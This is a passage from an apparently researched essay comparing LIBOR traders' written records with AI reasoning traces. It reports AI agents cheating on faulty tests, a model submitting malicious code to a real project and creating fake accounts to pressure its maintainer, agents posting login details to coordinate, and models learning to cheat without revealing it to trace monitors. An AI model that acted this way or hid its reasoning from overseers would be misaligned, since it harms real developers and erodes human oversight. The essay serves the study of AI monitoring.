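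Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two later models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, reports that their reasoning about being graded was also "not always verbalized". The two are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5's traces were harder to follow than those of earlier models because they were denser and contained more jargon.

### Cheating that spreads

If traders were candid because manipulation had become routine, the equivalent would be a model cheating openly because others around it did. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this on more than 20,000 AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks). Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests, but one test was faulty, and an agent could pass it only by cheating. The instructions forbade cheating and told the agent to stop and explain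 if it couldn't do the task honestly.

Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams that could see what their teammates had submitted and whether the automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. In their traces, the agents that cheated often gave the acceptance as their reason. One wrote, "past team records suggest this approach was deemed acceptable".

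A junior trader at RBS might have given the same reason for asking a colleague what rate he wanted. But Vaid warns that a trace can omit the real cause, and relies more on experiments that kept the cheat the same and changed only how the record described it. Adding a line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance cut the share of agents that copied the cheat from 96 to 68 per cent. Approval clearly mattered, although most agents copied the cheat without it. The record may also have led them to copy it simply by showing them a method that worked.

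The habit formed much faster than it did at NASA or RBS, and it was easier to lose. Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70 per cent cheated on another problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. Traders keep their habits when they move to a new desk, but most of this effect disappeared when the conversation ended.

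Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and some models were much harder to influence. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time.

### A model that said the attack would be harmful

A model might also write openly about an action because it treats the action as allowed. The best evidence comes from an incident in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute was testing Mythos 5's hacking skills. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but it also had access to the real internet. In nine of 43 runs, it acted outside the exercise in ways that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer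 to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

The model wrote in its trace that the code-sharing site GitHub was probably "genuinely real" (quoted in iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*). Yet it treated the developers it found there as characters in the exercise. This is the model's equivalent of Tom Hayes's defence, because the attack might have been legitimate if the developers had been fictional.

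Researchers can return a model to roughly the state it was in before it acted and question it there, which nobody could do with Hayes just before he sent a request in 2008. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, returned to the moment before the model submitted the malicious code. They edited its summary of its earlier work, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then either let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet, or asked it about the attack.

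After about four such edits, Mythos 5 wrote in most runs that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. After 16 edits, it still continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models compared often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all made by Anthropic, showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

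Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. In 90 per cent of its answers it pointed to a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. In 12 per cent it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the world was artificial, although the date was correct. Sometimes it argued that the exercise must be solvable and that the attack was the only way left to solve it, which assumes that the attack was part of the exercise. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid reason, all of which favoured carrying on, and they call this a form of "motivated reasoning".

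Hayes's account was much better than Mythos 5's excuses, since people who had designed a similar benchmark agreed with part of it. The model's excuses are closer to the story that RBS's senior yen trader prepared for angry hedge funds, but the trader had another reason in mind and wrote it down. Nothing here shows that Mythos 5 was holding back a truer explanation. It may simply judge differently when asked a direct question than when it is deep in a task.

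This makes the trace less useful even when it describes the action accurately. In a separate incident, Anthropic's monitoring system would probably have missed the misconduct because the model's trace contained an excuse for it. Traces often contained no excuse at all. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 per cent of attacking runs included any written reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

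Traces were more informative about why models stopped. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason written when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
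| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Neither Opus 5.5 nor GPT-5.5 ever tried to deliver malicious code. But GPT-5.5 sometimes developed and tested attacks, which Opus 5.5 never did. GPT-5.5's traces suggest it might have gone further if the attack had been easier.

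### When the model writes that nothing is real

Banter has no close counterpart in AI reasoning traces, because a model writing a trace has no friends to amuse or client to flatter. The nearest case is a model that describes an attack while also writing that the situation is pretend. In 89 per cent of the simulated exercises, GPT-6 Astra wrote, correctly, that its tool results were fabricated. Its attacks might therefore be weak evidence of what it would do on the real internet, just as a broker's promise to Hayes might be weak evidence of what the broker did next.

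The defence has two weaknesses. First, the exercise's instructions put those targets out of bounds whether or not they were real. Second, models also write that something is simulated when it is real, as Mythos 5 did about the maintainer. OpenAI found reasoning about being in a simulation in 0.76 per cent of its staff's traffic with a model, even though the work was real. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating misconduct as serious evidence even if the model describes the setting as a simulation in its trace.

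### Whether a model can write for a different reader

Hearing about an investigation was enough to make the RBS submitter start writing false refusals. A model could do the same only if it could control its trace, and in 2026 OpenAI tested whether models can. Its paper *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes more than 13,000 tasks, each of which paired an ordinary problem with an instruction about the trace, such as to reason only in lowercase letters or to avoid a certain word.

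The 13 models followed the instruction between 0.1 and 15.4 per cent of the time. They often wrote that they were breaking it, then kept breaking it. Telling them that someone was monitoring their traces raised these rates only slightly.

This suggests that current models are candid partly because they are bad at concealing their reasoning. A trader who forgot about the archive could become careful as soon as he remembered it, but telling a model that someone will read its reasoning makes much less difference, at least to this kind of control.

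OpenAI acknowledges, however, that writing in lowercase is a poor proxy for hiding a plan. Larger models had somewhat more control over their reasoning than smaller ones, but control fell when models reasoned for longer or had more reinforcement learning. Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026) found in *The First Few Tokens Matter* that part of models' inability to control their reasoning is shallow and can be changed. Mythos Preview's unwritten reasoning about graders also shows that a trace can omit something important without any instruction to omit it.

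Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test, as traders did when they heard about an investigation. Mythos 5 wrote in only 2 per cent of its traces that the hacking exercise might be a test of its alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified such a test 45 per cent of the time. Newer Claude models raised the possibility much more often and attacked far less. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether these models are better behaved or just better at spotting a test.

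### Tasks that need the writing

The idea that people wrote candidly because it helped them do their work fits models better than traders. A trader could often walk across the floor and talk to someone instead of sending a message, but a model has no way to carry out a long chain of reasoning without writing it down. This probably explains part of the link Guan and colleagues found between longer traces and better monitoring.

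Reading the trace failed most clearly on tasks that need hardly any reasoning. Some tests gave the model broken tools or left out information it needed, then checked whether it admitted that it couldn't finish. To misbehave, the model only had to say it had done the work, and some models did so without leaving any sign in the trace. Similarly, UBS's Swiss franc submissions left few written requests because a standing habit of rounding in the traders' favour needed no discussion. In the other outcome-property tests, most of the cases that the trace reader seemed to have missed turned out to be labelling errors.

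Models also write to keep track of long tasks, periodically summarising their work so far and continuing from the summary. The original summaries in the July incident used words such as "persona" for real people, which may have helped the mistake persist.

iTnews reports that in another run, Mythos 5 publicly posted its GitHub login details so that other agents taking the same test could use them. It later left them written instructions for coordinating. Like traders at different banks, the agents could cooperate only by leaving messages.

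Developers can make reasoning easier to monitor by using a smaller model that reasons for longer. Guan and colleagues found that such a model can match a larger one that reasons briefly and that its trace is easier to monitor, though it costs more to run. But as models improve, they may need to write out less of their reasoning, perhaps only a line for a plan that takes a page today. Anthropic reported that an early version of Mythos Preview could do substantially more reasoning in a single pass through its layers than its predecessor could.

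### No career to protect

A trader who wrote "no emails anymore" was protecting his job and perhaps his freedom. A model has neither to lose and earns no bonus if it cheats successfully, so we can't explain its candour by saying that it underestimated the penalty, or take its silence as a sign of a guilty conscience. Investigators of traders also had to work with whatever messages survived, while a developer can run the same model through the same situation hundreds of times and keep every trace, including those in which nothing went wrong.

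A model's habits come from its training and can change sharply from one version to the next. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60 per cent of the simulated exercises, and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 per cent, though some of that difference may be because the models recognised that they were being tested. In September 2026, Anthropic reviewed similar incidents and reported that its models had repeatedly disregarded evidence that they were on the real internet and taken harmful actions to finish a task. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them complete the task, but they had no access to the training data and call their evidence indirect.

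If they are right, nobody intended to teach Mythos 5 to make excuses in its trace. Developers could also unintentionally teach a model to leave things out. In a 2025 experiment at OpenAI, penalizing a model for incriminating traces taught it to cheat without writing about it.

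## Whether training would teach AI systems to stop

After a single investigation, the RBS submitter learned to refuse a request in writing and grant it by phone. A model learns from its scores over many thousands of attempts, so whoever sets the scores strongly influences what it writes down. If a trace shows that a model is cheating, the obvious response is to lower its score.

### OpenAI's experiment

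*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes what happened when OpenAI tried this. While training what was then its most advanced model to write code, the company first used GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, to read the traces without penalizing them.

During training, the advanced model found two ways to cheat on almost any task. It could end the program before all the tests had run, or make the software skip tests. A simple text search could find both afterwards, so the researchers could count how many cases GPT-4o had caught. GPT-4o caught 60 per cent when it was given only the model's actions and final output, and 95 per cent when it was also given the traces. It flagged the skipped tests before the researchers had noticed them.

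The researchers then trained a less advanced model to repair faulty code. They told it not to edit the tests but did not prevent it from doing so. They counted a solution as cheating if it passed only because of such edits. When the score depended only on the tests, the model cheated more as training went on. It described the cheating so plainly in its trace that a reader who saw only the trace eventually caught almost every case.

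Another copy of the model earned its reward only if its code passed the tests and the reader did not flag its trace. It solved more tasks honestly and cheated less overall. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the reader now caught almost none of the cheating.

Early in training, the penalty had looked like a clear success, because it produced more honest solutions and no extra cheating. About a quarter of the way through, cheating that the reader missed began to rise quickly. A developer who knew when this would happen could stop training before it did. But the researchers saw the rise only because they had built tasks that let them detect cheating without the trace, and many real tasks offer no such check.

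The researchers also tried leaving the traces unpenalized during training and using the reader only as a filter afterwards. The model attempted each task up to 32 times, and the researchers kept the first attempt that the reader accepted. Few of the accepted solutions were cheats. But by the middle of training, the model often failed to produce an acceptable solution in its 32 attempts. This is inconvenient, but the developer can at least see that something is wrong.

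### How a penalty removes the words and leaves the conduct

Suppose that a task is so hard that an honest attempt passes the tests only 30 per cent of the time, while cheating always works if the model can write out its plan and works 90 per cent of the time if it can't. An attempt scores 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Under the penalty, it also scores 0 if the reader flags the trace. With these invented numbers, the average scores are:

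| What the model does | Passes the tests | Reader flags the trace | Score without penalty | Score with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 30% | 0% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Cheats and writes about it | 100% | 95% | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Cheats without writing about it | 90% | 5% | 0.90 | 0.86 |

Without the penalty, open cheating scores best, so training reinforces both the cheating and the candour. The penalty makes open cheating score worst, but honest work still scores no better than silent cheating, because the tests can't distinguish the two. A model can learn to cheat silently without wanting to deceive anyone, because training reinforces whatever scores well.

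Training can only reinforce what a model tries, though. If the model hardly ever cheats silently at first, the penalty pushes it towards honest work, which scores 0.30 instead of 0.05. Once a few silent cheats occur by chance, they score much better, so they become more common. This would explain why the penalty helped at first in OpenAI's experiment.

The outcome also depends on how well the cheat works when the model can't write about it. If *q* is the share of silent cheats that pass the tests, silent cheating scores better than honest work when:

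0.95 × *q* > 0.30, or *q* > 32%

Editing a test takes little planning, so *q* is high. A cheat that needed pages of planning might work only 10 per cent of the time without a written trace, and the same penalty would then favour honesty.

### Why candour might last

The best reason to expect models to stay candid is that *q* is probably low for the most dangerous conduct, which requires long planning that a model has to write down. Anthropic makes a version of this argument about Mythos Preview. It has little confidence that any leading model gives a complete account of its reasoning, but it argues that Mythos Preview probably isn't reasoning in a sophisticated way about anything it leaves out of its trace.

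Developers can also leave the trace ungraded, so that it never affects the score. They can still read it and penalize bad conduct that they find in the model's actions. Baker and colleagues recommend this policy but acknowledge that it carries a "monitorability tax", since a developer might have to accept a slightly less capable model or pay more to run it. Some of the usual aims of grading traces can be met more easily in other ways. For example, a separate model can summarize the reasoning for users without exposing them to dangerous information.

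### Why it might not

Models could learn to conceal their reasoning even if developers are wise enough not to penalize traces directly. Baker and colleagues list several ways training could shape traces indirectly. A developer who penalizes length to save money encourages the model to leave things out. If users choose between answers after seeing summaries of the reasoning, their preferences affect the reasoning too. Because the same model writes both the trace and the answer, habits it learns from graded answers can spread to the trace.

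Using the reader only to find faults in the training tasks still affects what training rewards. Developers fix the flaws the reader detects, so training continues to reward models for exploiting the remaining flaws, which are the ones they exploit without writing about it. OpenAI was using a reader this way, though the researchers had found no evidence of harm from it.

Anthropic tries to limit this problem by keeping its monitoring separate from its training. When monitoring reveals a misbehaviour, staff build a simple test that reproduces it, then train the model on a third set of examples. In one check, the company asked Mythos Preview to rewrite records of cheating to make them less noticeable to its monitoring system. After a single attempt, the monitor still rated every type of cheating as severe. When the model could see the monitor's reasoning and retry repeatedly, about 40 per cent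 of the types were rated below severe. The second result illustrates the effect of repeated feedback, although Anthropic considers that situation unrealistically hard because it does not train models against this monitor.

The optimistic case therefore depends partly on whether developers can avoid grading reasoning traces. OpenAI and Anthropic both try to avoid it, and both have graded traces by accident.

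### The accident at Anthropic

In April 2026 Anthropic reported that a technical error had given its scoring code access to Mythos Preview's traces in about 8 per cent of reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In some cases the scoring code included models that predicted which responses people would prefer, so a trace might have gained or lost points just for how it sounded.

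The company does not know whether this significantly changed the model's reasoning, but it thinks it plausible that this had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets. In one test, models had to complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. Earlier models almost never succeeded in runs with long traces, while Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8 per cent of them. That is still rare, and a more capable model might have improved even without this change.

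Anthropic also describes a slower way that models could learn to keep harmful content out of their reasoning traces. Early in training, its models learn to imitate transcripts from previous models, which had imitated older ones. Some of the oldest models in this chain had an incentive to leave such content out. The habit could therefore persist for several generations after developers stopped rewarding it, much as the pharmacy's duplicate claims outlasted the official who started them.

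Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, counted three incidents in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. Before the 8 per cent error, another had exposed less than 0.01 per cent of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of training. Claude Opus 4's traces had also influenced its oversight, apparently because Anthropic's priorities were unclear.

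Redwood estimated that someone who looked at 100 random samples of what the scoring code received would probably have found the largest error, provided they knew what to look for. If 8 per cent of samples were faulty, the chance of seeing none in 100 would be:

0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.02%

The smaller error would have been much harder to find this way. If one sample in 10,000 were faulty, checking 100 samples would miss it 99 per cent of the time.

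The damage from these accidents may have been modest. Redwood noted that Anthropic's risk assessment of its models did not rely heavily on traces. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, thinks that Anthropic's models write down significantly less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, and that training is largely responsible. But he doesn't think the accidents are the main cause. He suspects that the models don't distinguish sharply between the trace and the answer, and sometimes do their thinking in the answer, where it affects the score. If he is right, Anthropic could follow its policy perfectly and still train its models to write down less of their reasoning.

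### The accident at OpenAI

In the same review, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding this mistake, but in May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had made the mistake too. The company had built a system to detect trace grading automatically, and when it checked past training runs, it found that some of its grader models had been able to read traces. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5 per cent of attempts.

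OpenAI concluded that this was unlikely to have done much harm. It found no easily measurable difference in the scores graders gave when they could see the trace. The models' monitorability scores also stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and again found no effect on that score, but it did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking. It also ran experiments in which it deliberately graded traces. All but one of these experiments involved more affected samples than any released model had, and the properties it measured did not change substantially.

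Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees. Redwood had seen a draft of OpenAI's report and persuaded OpenAI to add missing information. The reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused.

Much of the remaining concern is about things that models rarely write. Suppose that a model mentions a desire for power in 0.1 per cent of the affected attempts, and that the grader lowers its score whenever it does. In a million attempts, this would happen:

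1,000,000 × 1.5% × 0.1% = 15 times

An average monitorability score would not reveal such a rare change. But the reviewer argues that OpenAI's training runs may be so large that even a tiny fraction of one involves more training than nearly all published experiments on the subject. The reviewer overstates this fraction tenfold, apparently because of a multiplication error. This weakens the argument somewhat but doesn't refute it.

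The reviewer estimated a roughly 3 per cent chance that the accident had suppressed such admissions. Even if it had, the model would probably still write about a harmful action while carrying it out, so monitoring would work about as well as before. But developers would lose the earlier warning they occasionally get from a stray remark that shows what a model is inclined to do before it has a chance to do it.

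OpenAI's conclusion also depends on trust. The reviewer said that the evidence would not convince a reader who suspected the company of reporting selectively.

### Silence without a penalty

Even if developers never graded a trace, ordinary training might make traces less informative. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, trained small models on three kinds of task with deliberate flaws in the scoring. On hard mathematics problems, for example, the scoring accepted any negative number as correct. On these problems and on a task of translating theorems into computer code, the models learned to exploit the flaw while their traces still looked like genuine work, although nobody had penalized the traces.

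Adding a penalty made this worse in all three settings. In the third, a programming task, the model cheated less for roughly the first 400 of 1,500 training steps, then learned to evade the reader and went back to cheating. OpenAI had found the same pattern.

The researchers also worked out a limit on what any reader can learn. Suppose that a reader wants to know whether a program cheats and has already seen the question. Let *I* be the amount of information that the trace adds about this, measured in units based on natural logarithms. The most that the trace can improve the best possible reader's accuracy is:

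√(2 × *I*)

If *I* is 0.005, the gain is at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points. If *I* is zero, even a perfect reader learns nothing from the trace. A trace can also contain plenty of information about the model's output without helping the reader. It might show exactly how a program will be laid out but not whether the program cheats.

Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, isolated the effect of a faulty score. They trained three models on three tasks, once with a score that matched the instructions and once with a score that rewarded something else. In one task, the instructions set a word limit, but the faulty score rewarded only answers that exceeded it. Models trained on faulty scores did what the score rewarded 87 per cent of the time on average, compared with 5 per cent for models trained on matching scores. A reader of the models'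 reasoning traces caught only 18 per cent of these cases.

"Concealment" may be the wrong word for this, because training had changed what the model did without giving it a reason it could write down. On the word-limit task, some answers were three times too long, while the traces mostly discussed how to stay within the limit. The model had read the instructions, but nothing it had read stated the real rule for earning points. Cheating on the tasks, especially the word-limit task, also took little planning, so the results are weaker evidence about misconduct that requires a long plan.

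### Evidence that training helps

Other experiments suggest that ordinary training makes traces easier to monitor, at least for a while. OpenAI had already seen this in two of its own models. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) examined it more systematically in two small models, scoring monitorability from 0 to 1, mostly with hint tests like OpenAI's.

| Training material | Gain in the first 300 steps | Further gain by step 800 |
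|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All types combined | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Programming | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Monitorability improved mostly early in training, then levelled off or slipped. The training material mattered a great deal, and practice at following detailed instructions helped most, even when the researchers added it after other training. Greater capability did not by itself make models more transparent, and sometimes the two moved in opposite directions.

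These results seem to contradict those of Yan and Hewitt, but the two groups measured different things. A hint is in the question, so a model can mention it by paying closer attention to what it has just read. Xiong and colleagues found that the gains were associated with more attention to the question and more uniform responses, not with greater reliance on the model's trace. In Yan and Hewitt's experiment, the misconduct came from training, so closer attention to the question would not have revealed its cause. Training may therefore make models more candid about influences in their input without making them more candid about habits they have acquired.

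### Predicting which scores do harm

Yan and Hewitt also point to research suggesting that traces become obscure when a score for the trace conflicts with the score for the output. The two scores conflict if the model would lose marks on its trace for truthfully describing what it is doing.

A rule that the model must write in capital letters creates no conflict, because the model can still admit to cheating while following it. Rewarding sound reasoning steps can even help, since writing them down leads the model towards a better answer. A penalty for mentioning cheating creates a conflict if cheating is still the best way to pass the tests. So does a strict length limit on a task that takes many steps, because the model has to abbreviate its reasoning until nobody else can follow it.

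In experiments on programming and on keeping track of coin flips, monitorability fell only when the two scores conflicted. The conflicting scores were also harder to train on, which may explain why some earlier attempts to teach concealment failed. Developers can look for such conflicts before they start training. But the prediction works best for tasks in which the model needs its trace, and it assumes that the trace starts out informative. It wouldn't have helped anyone foresee the problem in the word-limit task, where the trace wasn't scored.

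### Training candour back in

The claim that any pressure on traces teaches concealment is too strong, because some kinds of pressure make traces more informative. Anwar and colleagues added a reward for traces that help to predict the model's own output. For each question, the model wrote 16 traces. The reward compared how likely the output was after its own trace with how likely it was, on average, after all 16. If the output had a probability of 0.5 after its own trace and 0.1 on average, the basic reward would be:

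ln(0.5 ÷ 0.1) ≈ 1.6

The reward would be zero if every trace made the output equally likely, because the trace would contain nothing specific about the output. Adding this reward largely kept the traces informative, even with a penalty from the reader. It also ended the cheating on the programming task, prevented it in mathematics, and reduced it in the translation task.

Developers may also be able to restore candour after a model has lost it. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes further training for a small model that had learned to hide its cheating from a reader. One version of this training raised the share of cheating a reader caught from 1.4 to 54.5 per cent, though the reader also wrongly flagged 20.1 per cent of the other solutions. The full version raised the share of genuinely correct solutions from 11.2 to 48.6 per cent.

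Yan and Hewitt instead had another model compare high-scoring and low-scoring answers and guess what the score actually rewarded. They then repeated the training with this guess included in half of the prompts, so that the model being trained learned to write about the real rule. The reader now caught 85 per cent of the misconduct, up from 18 per cent. One programming trace read, "We need to produce buggy solution". But the models still cheated 79 per cent of the time, and the reader raised more false alarms, including some about models trained on the correct score. A developer could use these traces to find the fault in the scoring, but would still have to correct it.

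Nobody has shown that these methods work on the largest models. They also require developers to influence traces deliberately, which the policy of leaving traces alone was meant to avoid. A developer who used one of these methods would need to check for misconduct without relying on the trace, because the trace could look more candid whether the method had worked or failed.

### Learning caution by reading

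LIBOR traders changed what they wrote after hearing about an investigation, before anyone had punished them. The text that models train on can also include news and research about how developers monitor them. For a model to become guarded from reading alone, it would have to learn that someone reads its traces, that knowledge would have to affect its behaviour, and it would need enough control over its traces to write them differently.

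Models can act on what they learn about graders. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) taught several versions of OpenAI's o3 that their grader wanted one thing and their users or developers wanted another. The versions came from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and later versions sided with the grader more often. A model like this might hide its reasoning if it believed that its grader disliked incriminating traces, although the experiment did not test that.

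Control is the weaker link, because current models can do little to change their traces, even when told they are being monitored. Developers could also try to keep descriptions of their monitoring out of the training text. Anthropic already searches for marker strings to exclude public datasets that it uses for alignment tests, but news articles don't contain them.

An experiment by Anwar and colleagues comes closer to testing the effect of reading. They trained a larger model on science questions, and in some runs the instructions described a scoring method that rewarded informative traces and explained how a model might exploit it. One way to try was to repeat the answer in the trace. The researchers counted how many traces contained the answer at least twice:

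| | Ordinary instructions | Instructions describing the scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Score depended only on the answer | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| Score also depended on the trace | 3.8% | 26.0% |

The description had little effect when the trace did not affect the score, and a much larger one when it did. Repeating the answer barely improved the model's score, and the model was sometimes open about why it was doing it. In one trace it noted that an answer matched and added, "That yields high MI", using the researchers' abbreviation for the quantity they were rewarding. Hiding a plan is far harder than repeating an answer, so concealment may not follow the same pattern. If it does, reading about monitoring would matter most when a developer also grades the traces, even by accident.
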